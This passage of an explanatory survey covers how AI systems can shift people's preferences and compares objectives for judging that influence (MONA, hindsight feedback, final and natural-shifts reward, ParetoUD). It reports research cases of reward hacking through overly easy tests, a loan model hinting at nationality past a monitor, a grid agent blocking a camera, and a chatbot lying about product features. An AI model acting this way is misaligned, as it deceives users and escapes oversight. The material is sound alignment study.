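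Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much the timing of ratings matters. In their main setting, a chatbot knows the features of several products and advises a buyer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. They trained one model on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome of the buyer's decision. A language model gave the ratings in both cases. They then had 200 people use the two chatbots and rate them from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

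| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two models received nearly the same ratings at the end of the conversation, although one led to far more regret. In one exchange, the model with immediate feedback falsely told a buyer that two products had 8K resolution. This influenced the buyer's beliefs but not their preference for 8K resolution. As with clickbait, the harm came after the feedback had ended.

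### How retraining makes a myopic system far-sighted

A system that looks only one step ahead can still act as if it had a long horizon if its score for that step measures something long-term. For example, some recommenders predict how long a user will keep watching after each possible recommendation, then pick the recommendation with the longest predicted time. Carroll and colleagues show what happens when developers repeatedly deploy such a system, collect new data and retrain the predictor.

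To illustrate with Bob, suppose each session has three steps, and the system predicts his real-time score for the rest of the session. The initial system normally leaves him alone but occasionally tries conspiracy theories, so the predictor has data on both.

| Data the predictor learns from | Predicted total if the system starts with a conspiracy theory | Predicted total if it starts by leaving Bob alone |
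|---|---|---|
| Initial system | −100 − 100 + 10 = −190 | 30 |
| System after one retraining | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

In the initial data, a conspiracy theory usually leads to a bad session, because the system then goes back to leaving Bob alone, which influenced Bob hates. But once Bob is influenced, another conspiracy theory scores better than inaction in the same data. The retrained system therefore leaves natural Bob alone and keeps influenced Bob influenced. Under this new policy, an initial conspiracy theory leads to two more steps worth 100 each, so after the next retraining, the system influences Bob from the start.

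The loop is a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration. Retraining estimates the long-term value of each action under the current policy, and choosing the action with the highest estimate improves the policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that is best for the long-term measure. Its effective horizon is then the period that measure covers, even though the system never plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate estimates are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real recommenders also filter and re-rank their choices. It is unclear how much these complications weaken the effect.

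Other parts of the training process can have a similar effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study incentives that a learner has but normally doesn't act on. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that maximises only immediate reward should always defect, so regular cooperation means that future reward is affecting its behaviour.

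Simple myopic learners passed this test almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still trained only on immediate reward. The selection step favoured learners that had cooperated earlier, because that cooperation was now raising their reward.

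Even without this outer selection, the common algorithm Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −½ for defecting after defection. This made cooperation look better than it was for a single step.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. The rotation reduced cooperation to near its normal level in most versions of the test. It didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more.

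A retraining loop can arise even if the developers never choose a long-term measure. People publish the language model outputs they find useful, and later models learn from those outputs. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that training only on outputs that pass a filter is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. They trained a small model this way for five rounds on planning puzzles, using a computer program as the filter. The number of solved puzzles roughly tripled in two domains and rose fivefold in the third. Later versions also found longer plans. In one domain, these reached about 35 steps, while the original model's plans had mostly stopped at 20.

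This experiment did not directly test influence on people, because the filter only checked whether a plan worked. But if users tend to keep conversations that changed their minds, the same process would reward changing their minds.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A myopic agent could still do useful long-term work if someone else did the looking ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this kind, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer predicts how useful each action will be later and adds this to the immediate reward. The agent then maximises

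r_immediate(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

for the current step only. It can follow a long plan if the overseer approves of every step, but it has no incentive to set up a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

This could distinguish therapy from flattery, which have the same numbers in the earlier examples. Suppose the overseer adds 20 points to a therapy session for the good it will do next week. The agent then compares 20 for the session with 5 for a free week and offers the session. If the overseer adds nothing for flattery, the agent compares 0 with 5 and doesn't flatter. The reward functions don't settle this value judgement, so the overseer has to make it.

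Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which agents could exploit their reward over several steps. None of the tasks involves a person whose preferences change.

- A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, according to separate tests.
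- A language model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor didn't notice. The MONA model did not use nationality.
- An agent in a small grid has to push one box into a hole. Ordinary training taught it to block a camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

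The grid experiment also varied the horizon. With a perfect overseer, a one-step horizon was enough to produce the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led to cheating. With a less accurate overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons let the agent do the task without cheating.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the published data from a neural-network version of the grid task. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best version still showed no cheating, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that usually fails the task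 has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts at the time. The agent also still has an incentive to win approval within a single step, for example by persuading the overseer that an action is useful. If the overseer is also the user, this is the kind of influence that myopia failed to prevent.

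The approval must also be a prediction, not a report of what happened. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The cheating returned, because the agent learned to hint at nationality in ways the copy picked up.

So they are wary of hindsight feedback like that of Liang and colleagues, which rewards an agent after an evaluator has seen the results. Liang and colleagues reduce the risk by simulating the outcome with a model that isn't given the chatbot's advice, so the advice can't distort the simulation. That helps a buyer who wanted 8K resolution all along and can now check whether the product has it, but it would not help Bob, who looks back on the conspiracy theories as a conspiracy theorist and gives them 100.

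## Can one reward function judge the whole course of events?

Bob would refuse the conspiracy theories before any influence and ask for more afterwards. A designer who wants to judge the whole run with one reward function therefore has to choose which one to use. The obvious candidates are Bob's reward functions at the start and at the end. Carroll and colleagues also consider the reward functions he would have had without the agent, and one that the designers simply declare correct.

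If designers choose one of the person's possible reward functions before the agent acts and score every step by it, they have a guarantee that no other policy is better than the agent's best policy by every reward function, because none has a higher total by the chosen one. This is a case of the weighted sum with fixed weights, with all the weight on one function. But nothing limits how badly the policy scores by the other functions, and the guarantee fails if the agent can affect which function the designers use or if the function changes from step to step.

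### The initial reward function

The initial-reward objective scores everything by θ₀, the person's cognitive state at the start:

U_IR(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁) + … + R_θ₀(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁).

Using one reward function throughout works well in the flattery example. Doing nothing ten times totals 50 under the strict function, while the influencing policy totals 5, so the agent doesn't flatter. Flattery would still make the user more generous, but the agent never counts the generous scores.

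Developers come close to this objective if they learn a user's reward function once and then train a system on long simulated conversations with that user. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may then encourage these ways of thinking, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

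They call this problem reward lock-in, after "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function. Ten conspiracy theories then give a total reward of 1,000, so the system shows him nothing else. If he recovered, it would ignore his new wishes and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Relearning his reward function every few months might not help, because Bob would give the same answers if he were still a conspiracy theorist.

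Lock-in can be more active when people act on their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot and a person make soup together. A finished dish is worth 25 points. The person also gets θ points for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate they deliver. Doing either job makes them like it more. Each onion they add moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate they deliver halves it.

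Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, so they enjoy only plates. One onion would raise θ to ½, and they would start choosing onion work, which earns no extra reward under their initial function. A robot with the initial-reward objective therefore has a reason to block the person from picking up an onion, even if that onion would help to finish a dish. This is a thought experiment, and nobody trained a robot to test it.

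### The Writer's Curse

Scoring the whole course of events by the initial reward function doesn't always preserve that function. Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from Parfit, that they call the Writer's Curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score it at −10 per step.

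The remaining numbers here are invented. Derek's ambitious reward function gives 10 for each step he spends as a poet, and both of his reward functions give 0 for any step when he isn't one. If the assistant encourages him at one step, he is an unhappy poet at the next. If it does nothing, he isn't a poet at the next step and has his old ambition.

If the assistant encourages Derek at each of ten steps, he is a poet for nine of them. Under his initial reward function, this totals 90 and doing nothing totals 0, so the assistant keeps encouraging him. As he lives through it, Derek scores the first step at 0 and each of the other nine at −10. The damage has no limit, because the assistant would do the same if he scored his life as a poet at −1,000.

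Carroll and colleagues think it wrong to keep someone permanently dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they no longer have. A defender of the objective could reply that Derek wanted poetry more than happiness and knew that it might make him miserable. The reply has some force, since his two functions conflict and neither is obviously mistaken. It is less convincing in another of their examples, in which a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI system can raise the target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. This result scores 0 under his initial function, up from −1, but −5 under his new one, so he feels worse than before even though he is drinking the amount he first wanted to.

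### Acting on present wishes

A system that acts on people's present wishes avoids some of these problems. People learn from experience, and societies revise their views, for instance about which animals deserve protection. A system that kept the standards from when it was trained would end up applying outdated ones, and it might slow these changes if millions of people relied on it. A system that follows present wishes is also easier to correct, because a request to stop is a present wish.

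But two quite different agents fit this description. One plans to satisfy each wish when it comes and adds up the results. That is the real-time objective, which rewards the agent for making people easier to please. The other asks at every step what would be best by the reward function in force now, and does that. Everitt and colleagues call this second approach current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. At step k, the agent chooses its action to maximise

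R_θₖ(sₖ, aₖ) + R_θₖ(sₖ₊₁, aₖ₊₁) + … + R_θₖ(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁).

At the next step it repeats the calculation with θₖ₊₁.

The agent's behaviour depends on whether it foresees that its reward function will change. In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the agent receives a corrected one if it passes the user. An agent that foresees the change avoids the user, because its later self would otherwise stop collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always act on its present reward function has no reason to detour, so it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

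Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing between them according to whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. An assistant for a person whose values develop seems to need the kind that lets users change it. But the proof that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is reasonable when the function is a program inside a machine, but false when it represents a person's preferences, because the person also acts on them, as the cook in Overcooked does.

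Carroll and colleagues point out that this is essentially the initial-reward objective restarted at every step. If Bob recovers by chance, the system now leaves him alone. The assistant encourages Derek while he is ambitious and stops once he is an unhappy poet. Stopping brings back his ambition, so the assistant encourages him again. With the numbers above, he is a poet at every second step, and his scores as he lives through the ten steps add up to −50.

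Acting on present wishes can also produce a policy that every reward function ranks below doing nothing. In the x-then-y example, the agent takes x while the early function is in force, intending to take it again, and then takes y under the late function. It does what the person wants each time and doesn't try to change anyone. This argument is not in either paper.

There is also a practical difficulty in that the system has to keep monitoring people to know what they want, which reduces their privacy. Another is that a person can have several wishes at once. Alice may crave a burger and still want to be someone who refuses it, so "what she wants now" doesn't determine which wish the system should satisfy.

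### The final reward function

The final-reward objective uses θ_H, the person's cognitive state after the last step:

U_FR(ξ) = R_θ_H(s₀, a₀) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁) + … + R_θ_H(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁).

The final-reward objective is based on the idea that people are usually better judges of an experience after they have had it. It does well in the clickbait example, where a trusting user gives 2 points to each news item and 3 to each piece of clickbait, while a user who has seen any clickbait gives 1 and 0. Ten news items total 20 points by the final reward function. If the system shows even one piece of clickbait, the user ends up disillusioned and gives the whole run at most 9 points, so the system shows only news. Under the initial-reward objective, the system shows clickbait all ten times, because the trusting user's reward function gives each piece 3 points, though a real user would stop enjoying it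 after the first.

The weakness is that the agent can choose the reward function used to evaluate it. The following calculation for the flattery example is also not in Carroll and colleagues' paper.

| Policy | Total by the strict function | Total by the generous function | Function at the end | Final-reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten inactions | 50 | 250 | Strict | 50 |
| Nine inactions, then influence | 45 | 245 | Generous | 245 |

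Ten inactions score higher than the second policy under both functions, but the final-reward objective gives the second policy 245 points and ten inactions only 50. A single act of flattery at the last step causes this, because the generous function then scores the whole run. The agent loses 5 points once and gains the generous function's extra points ten times, so flattery raises the total whenever the extra is more than half a point per step. Under the real-time objective, the extra would have to be more than 5 points.

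Even over a single step, the objective favors showing Bob a conspiracy theory. Doing so scores 100, because he has already changed by the time he judges it, while leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues describe the objective as "carte blanche" for influence.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that RLHF resembles judging the whole course of events by the final reward function. An annotator reads a whole reply before comparing it with another, and their preferences may change while they read. Flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts could all lead the annotator to favour a reply. This resemblance depends on treating each word or part of a word as a step. If a step is a whole reply, RLHF looks more like the myopic objective. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is a stretch to say that a reader's preferences change with every word, and they have to assume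 that annotators return to the same initial state for each new reply.

### Judging with hindsight

A late judgement can be safer than an early one, as with Liang and colleagues' chatbots. An annotator who rates a chatbot's advice before knowing the result has to predict it, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. Showing the annotator a simulated outcome first removes the need to predict.

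Besides ratings and regrets, Liang and colleagues measured how well people's decisions met their needs. A purchase without the required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, worse than buying nothing, while those who used the chatbot trained with hindsight averaged 0.43. Immediate ratings correlated with these scores only in the second group.

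Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. Training only on shopping conversations raised a model's score on a question-answering test for made-up facts from 0.41 to 0.52 with hindsight feedback, and lowered it to 0.38 with immediate feedback. Changes in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were much smaller. A language model provided the training feedback and simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues expect decisions with many stages to need more elaborate simulations.

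Hindsight helps these buyers because their preferences stay fixed. In the flattery example, the preferences change and nobody has a false belief about what happened. The generous user will still give the whole run 245 after reviewing an accurate record of it.

### The reward functions a person would have had anyway

Another way to stop the agent choosing its judge is to use the reward functions that the person would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues call this natural-shifts reward:

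U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ).

At each step, the score is an average over the person's possible reward functions, each weighted by the probability that the person would have had it at that time under the inaction policy, π_noop. Carroll had used the idea in earlier work on recommender systems. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar counterfactual reward function, but its default policy can include actions. In their grid, for example, the default is to walk to the user and stay there, which is how the agent can tell that it should collect diamonds.

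This objective reduces lock-in. Suppose again that Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Without the system, he would return to his natural reward function after one step. The system therefore shows him one conspiracy theory, worth 100, and then leaves him alone for nine steps, worth 10 each. This works only if the system keeps the forecast it made at the start. If it made a new one at every step, it would find a conspiracy theorist each time and show him another conspiracy theory, so he would never recover.

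Natural-shifts reward doesn't help Derek, who would keep his ambition if the assistant did nothing. His ambitious function therefore scores every step, and the assistant makes him a poet. Using this objective also means giving up on improving people's reward functions beyond what would happen anyway. If a depressed patient would stay depressed without treatment, only the depressed function is used, and it scores free weeks higher than therapy.

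The natural-shifts score can also be highest for a policy that every reward function scores below an alternative. In the x-then-y example, the reward function changes in the same way whatever the agent does, so the natural-shifts score equals the real-time score, and the agent again takes x and then y. This happens because the weights move from one function to the other between the steps, even though the agent can't affect them. If the weights were the same at every step, the objective would be an ordinary weighted sum and would preserve agreement among the reward functions.

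The table compares the best policies under the three objectives, assuming that Bob starts with his natural function and that there are ten steps (two in the x-and-y example).

| Example | Initial reward | Final reward | Natural-shifts reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Never flatter | Flatter at the last step (both functions reject this) | Never flatter |
| x and y | x twice | y twice | x, then y (both functions reject this) |
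| Clickbait | Clickbait every time | News every time | Clickbait every time |
| Bob | Leave him alone | Conspiracy theories every time | Leave him alone |
| Derek | Encourage him | Encourage him, then stop at the last step | Encourage him |

Derek's result under final reward is the strangest. The assistant makes him a poet for nine steps, then stops encouraging him so that he is ambitious again at the end, when his reward function scores those years at 90.

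### Declaring one function correct

The privileged-reward objective scores every step by a reward function θ* that the designers choose:

U_PR(ξ) = R_θ*(s₀, a₀) + R_θ*(s₁, a₁) + … + R_θ*(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁).

Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with using one reward function to judge the whole course of events if that function leads to good results. But they doubt whether anyone can choose such a function for a system used by many kinds of people in many kinds of situations.

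Diana's AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise when she is tired. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's, so a rule based only on the mathematics must privilege the same reward function in both cases. Anyone who wants the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone can't accept such a rule.

The argument depends on reaching opposite verdicts on the two cases, which Carroll and colleagues do for the sake of argument, though they aren't sure they hold those views. Their table marks nudging Diana as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable, and they worry that nudging could be paternalistic. Someone who would respect a tired person's refusal can treat both cases alike. But one pair of cases with the same numbers and different right answers is enough to make the point, and a social media feed that affects hobbies, diets and politics probably contains many such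 pairs.

Bob's change differs from Diana's because his new preferences rest on false beliefs, while she may need no false belief to enjoy a run. *Moral Change or Noise?* looks for a similar distinction in studies where people's moral choices shift over time. An AI system should probably follow people's later choices if these reflect well-formed preferences, but designers might prefer to keep the earlier choices if people were just paying less attention to the information in front of them.

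### Idealised preferences

Philosophers have taken that thought further. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed judging actions by the reactions of an ideal observer, who knows and perceives everything. Richard Brandt's observer, proposed in 1959, is well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise a normal person. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in his proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. For a single user, θ* would be the reward function of an idealised version of that user.

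This could solve the problem with therapy. A patient who fully understood the treatment would want the sessions, so an agent that used this function would offer them, even though the depressed and recovered functions both reject them. The guarantee at the start of this section doesn't apply, because the patient will never have the idealised function. Whether that is an advantage depends on how far one trusts whoever worked it out.

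Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can find such a reward function. Designers can't ask people what they would want in the ideal state, since nobody can know everything. The alternative is to correct ordinary feedback for people's mistakes, which requires a model of those mistakes. For example, a method that assumes people are good at chess may conclude that a weak player is trying to lose. Theoretical results show that, in general, designers can't use behaviour alone to distinguish what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it.

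Current systems may already use a privileged function that nobody chose. Developers usually train one reward model on feedback from many people in many moods. If the model can't distinguish between the people or their moods, it learns a mixture that may not match any actual person at any time. The system then uses this mixture as the standard for everyone.

*Compass* (2026) takes a more practical approach and lets users write part of the standard themselves. It is a tool for video feeds that tries to follow users' "reflective preferences" (what they say they want on reflection) when these conflict with their scrolling. When users seem to be reconsidering, the tool suggests a preference they could add. It also annotates individual videos, reminds users of changes to their preferences and collects everything on a page they can edit.

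Because users can revise their preferences at any time, lock-in is less of a danger than with a reward function learned once. But the suggestions come from the same scrolling behaviour that the tool is supposed to correct, and the reminders are designed to encourage users to reflect. The system therefore partly shapes the preferences that users state.

Kanwal and Tran propose using the person's final view as a limit on the system instead of its goal. The system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet several constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events, as judged by their preferences at the end. Another limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. If D_coh measures that conflict at each step, the constraint is

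Σₜ γᵗ · D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh,

where sₜ includes the person's beliefs, and ε_coh is the total amount of conflict that the designers will tolerate.

Reflective endorsement would block the policy of making Derek a poet and keeping him one, since he ends up hating it. It would do little against flattery, because the user's final function gives the run 245 out of a possible 250 if the agent flatters only at the last step. It would do nothing for Bob, whose final function gives ten conspiracy theories the highest possible total. Kanwal and Tran also want separate bounds on manipulation, which would have to cover these cases. Under their framework, designers decide how much influence those bounds should allow.

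## Can the agent be limited to what every reward function accepts?

Carroll and colleagues also propose two cautious rules that don't rely on a single reward function. The first forbids the agent to influence the person at all. The second permits influence, but only if every reward function scores the result at least as high as inaction.

### Forbidding influence

The first rule, constrained real-time reward, maximises the real-time objective over the policies that satisfy

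P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

Each possible sequence of reward functions must be exactly as likely as it would be if the agent did nothing. This requirement stops the flattery and also helps Bob if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. He would recover after one step without the system, so the system has to leave him alone. The ten steps then have a real-time score of −100 + 9 × 10 = −10, while ten conspiracy theories would score 1,000.

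But the rule still permits x followed by y, because the reward function in that case changes in the same way under every policy. Both reward functions rank this sequence below doing nothing.

The constraint has gaps even where influence is possible. Like the formal definition of influence, it leaves out the reward function that follows the last action, so read strictly it lets a recommender end a run of news with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues presumably mean to exclude this, since the answer they give is news every time. The constraint also restricts only probabilities. Suppose a user is equally likely to take up painting or running, depending on which of two friends calls first. An agent that reversed the outcome each time would still satisfy the constraint, because both probabilities would stay at one half, much as they did when the agent in the chess example pressed the switch before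 the coin toss.

The rule is otherwise very strict, because it forbids good influence, such as therapy, as well as bad. Carroll and colleagues list the best policies for five of their examples, and under this rule the best policy is inaction in all five.

### At least as good as inaction

They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Inaction always passes this test, so the test alone could leave an agent idle when something better was available. The second rule, ParetoUD, therefore also requires the policy to be Pareto-efficient. The two requirements never conflict, because any policy that is better than a passing policy by one reward function, and at least as good by the rest, also passes.

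In the flattery example, each act of influence lowers both totals by 5 points. Only constant inaction passes, and it is also the best policy under both functions, so the agent loses no reward by being cautious. ParetoUD also rejects x followed by y, because −2 is less than 0. Neither result requires the reward functions to share a common scale.

The rule can also recommend action when the reward functions disagree about what is best. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can talk Taylor into either career, or it can do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. The numbers below are invented, but the rankings follow the paper.

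| What the system does | Stuck Taylor's score | Cook Taylor's score | Teacher Taylor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages cooking | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Encourages teaching | 5 | 4 | 10 |

No option is best by all three functions, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every function gives its lowest score to being stuck. Both careers are Pareto-efficient and inaction isn't, so the system has to help.

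ParetoUD doesn't determine which career to encourage. A coin toss between the careers gives average rewards of 5, 7 and 7 and is also Pareto-efficient. Nash bargaining with inaction as the disagreement point would select the coin toss. Without a further rule such as this, a company that sold cooking courses could have its assistant recommend cooking every time and still comply with ParetoUD.

The test generalises Pettigrew's 2022 proposal that a nudge is acceptable if the person judges it beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues extend this to long sequences of actions and to every reward function the person could come to have, including ones that neither the nudge nor ordinary life would produce. This makes their test much harder to pass.

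### One reward function can block everything

Suppose the system could show Bob fact-checks. His natural reward function scores them at 12, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. The function he would have as a conspiracy theorist scores them at −101, compared with −100 for leaving him alone. Pettigrew's test would allow the fact-checks if Bob kept his natural function throughout. ParetoUD forbids them because the second function scores them 1 point lower than leaving him alone, even though Bob would have that function only if the system had misled him.

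A single reward function's objection rules out a plan, however small the objection and however large the gains by other reward functions. More capable systems may also face more objections, because a more persuasive system could bring about more reward functions, and each can veto its plans.

Designers might want to add reward functions that could never arise, such as that of an ideally informed Taylor. Carroll and colleagues point out that this makes the test stricter but Pareto efficiency easier to satisfy. If the ideal Taylor scored both careers at −1 and being stuck at 0, neither career would pass. Inaction would also become Pareto-efficient, because every alternative would score lower on the new function. An added function can only remove options that would otherwise pass. Adding the function of an ideally informed patient who wants therapy therefore can't make therapy pass when the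 depressed and recovered functions score free weeks higher.

ParetoUD recommends inaction in four of the five examples Carroll and colleagues list. In the fifth, a man drinks more water if the system makes him anxious about dehydration, and ParetoUD recommends making him anxious. His original reward function scores the result above inaction. His new function gives it only −5, but would score drinking less even lower. The anxiety comes with the new function and lowers its scores for both outcomes, so it does not affect the comparison. The man feels worse than before, even though every reward function accepts the result. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as ensuring no harm to any self, but they mark this result as hard to assess.

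ParetoUD has a related weakness in the example of Alice's four evenings. Two refusals and two ordinary burgers total 0 by both of her reward functions, in any order. ParetoUD therefore accepts doing what she asks each evening, but it equally accepts ordering burgers when she is health-minded and refusing when she craves them, because its test doesn't consider which self is present at each step. Designers could use the real-time score to choose among the policies that ParetoUD accepts, which would favour doing what Alice asks by 4 to −4. Flattery would still be excluded, because ParetoUD would reject it before this comparison.

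### What counts as inaction?

Both rules depend on the baseline, and a recommender has to show its users something. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers who study how social media feeds amplify content most often compare those feeds with a reverse chronological one. Others use random recommendations, a different recommender or no platform at all as the baseline.

The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. In the clickbait example, ten news items total 20 under the trusting user's reward function and 10 under the disillusioned user's, while ten pieces of clickbait total 30 and 0 respectively. If news is the baseline, ParetoUD rules out clickbait because it scores lower under the disillusioned user's function. If the company already shows clickbait and treats continuing to do so as inaction, clickbait becomes the baseline. ParetoUD then rules out news because it scores lower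 under the trusting user's function, and the system keeps showing clickbait.

An assistant can at least stay silent, but a silent assistant may be worse than none, just as a smoke alarm that never sounds does harm if people have stopped watching the stove. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids this problem by modelling a world without the agent separately from anything the agent might do, and using the value of that world as the line between benefit and harm. In the paper's grid example, that value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from people's past work and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. If people stopped making improvements once they had an agent, even an idle one, inaction would be worth only 4.1. A policy worth 5 would then beat inaction but leave people worse off than they would be without the agent.

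Earlier work on side effects, which penalises an agent for making the world differ from a baseline, met similar difficulties. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that if the baseline is doing nothing, the agent escapes the penalty for any harm that doing nothing would also cause. For an agent on a road, following the road would be a better baseline, but such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general.

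If every reward function gives inaction a terrible score, almost any policy passes the test. Suppose inaction totals −100 by each of two functions. A policy that totals −99 by one and 500 by the other passes because both totals are above −100. It may even be Pareto-efficient, although it barely helps the self whose function gives it −99. If only one function gives inaction a terrible score, a policy that would prevent that outcome can fail the test because it scores lower than inaction by the other function.

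The baseline also needs a starting point. *Low impact agency* (2023) considers an agent that has already had a large effect and is then compared with a world in which it never acted. The agent has an incentive to reverse that effect, even if doing so causes harm. An assistant penalised in this way for changing a person might try to change them back. Designers can instead restart the comparison from the latest state at each step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that this removes the incentive to undo past effects, but warns that neither baseline is always safe. Restarting also makes past manipulation part of the new starting point.

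### Planning for the worst candidate

A related safeguard is for designers who have one aim but may have described it badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in situations like those the designer had in mind. The agent infers a range of reward functions that would have led to similar behaviour in training, then picks the route whose lowest score across these functions is highest.

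"Inverse Reward Design" tests this on grid maps called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward function for maps of dirt and grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer forgot to account for. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the candidate reward functions give it different scores. Suppose these scores are spread evenly from −10 to 10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximised the average might cross the lava, while one that plans for the worst score, −10, goes round it.

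The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward function literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. The tests used small simulated worlds in which the designer's aim never changed.

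Worst-case planning also needs a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a choice between two actions. If every candidate reward function gives the second action a score of 0, the robot takes the first only if every candidate scores it above 0. This gives each candidate almost the same veto as in ParetoUD. They compared several reference points, including one that kept the robot where it was when the candidates disagreed widely. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

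They also found it much more reliable to take the worst candidate separately at each step than over the whole route, although the per-step version can reject a plan that scores higher than the alternatives under every candidate. They suggest it did better here because the robot worked with a limited sample of candidates, and planning over the whole route requires a single sampled candidate to be suitably pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once.

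The drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises, so it would go round an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it goes round lava.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, 2026) applies worst-case planning to language models. It trains a policy to win as many comparisons as possible against the strongest competitor, under the least favourable preferences within a chosen distance of the estimated ones. If the true preferences lie within that distance, the trained policy is guaranteed a minimum win rate. Allowing for more possible preferences can lower this minimum but never raise it.

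Giving every candidate reward function a veto would rule out even more good options. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) examined ten reward models trained in the same way and found that they disagreed about the same replies. If each of the ten independently scored a good reply below the baseline 10% of the time, at least one would block it about 65% of the time.

### Asking or abstaining

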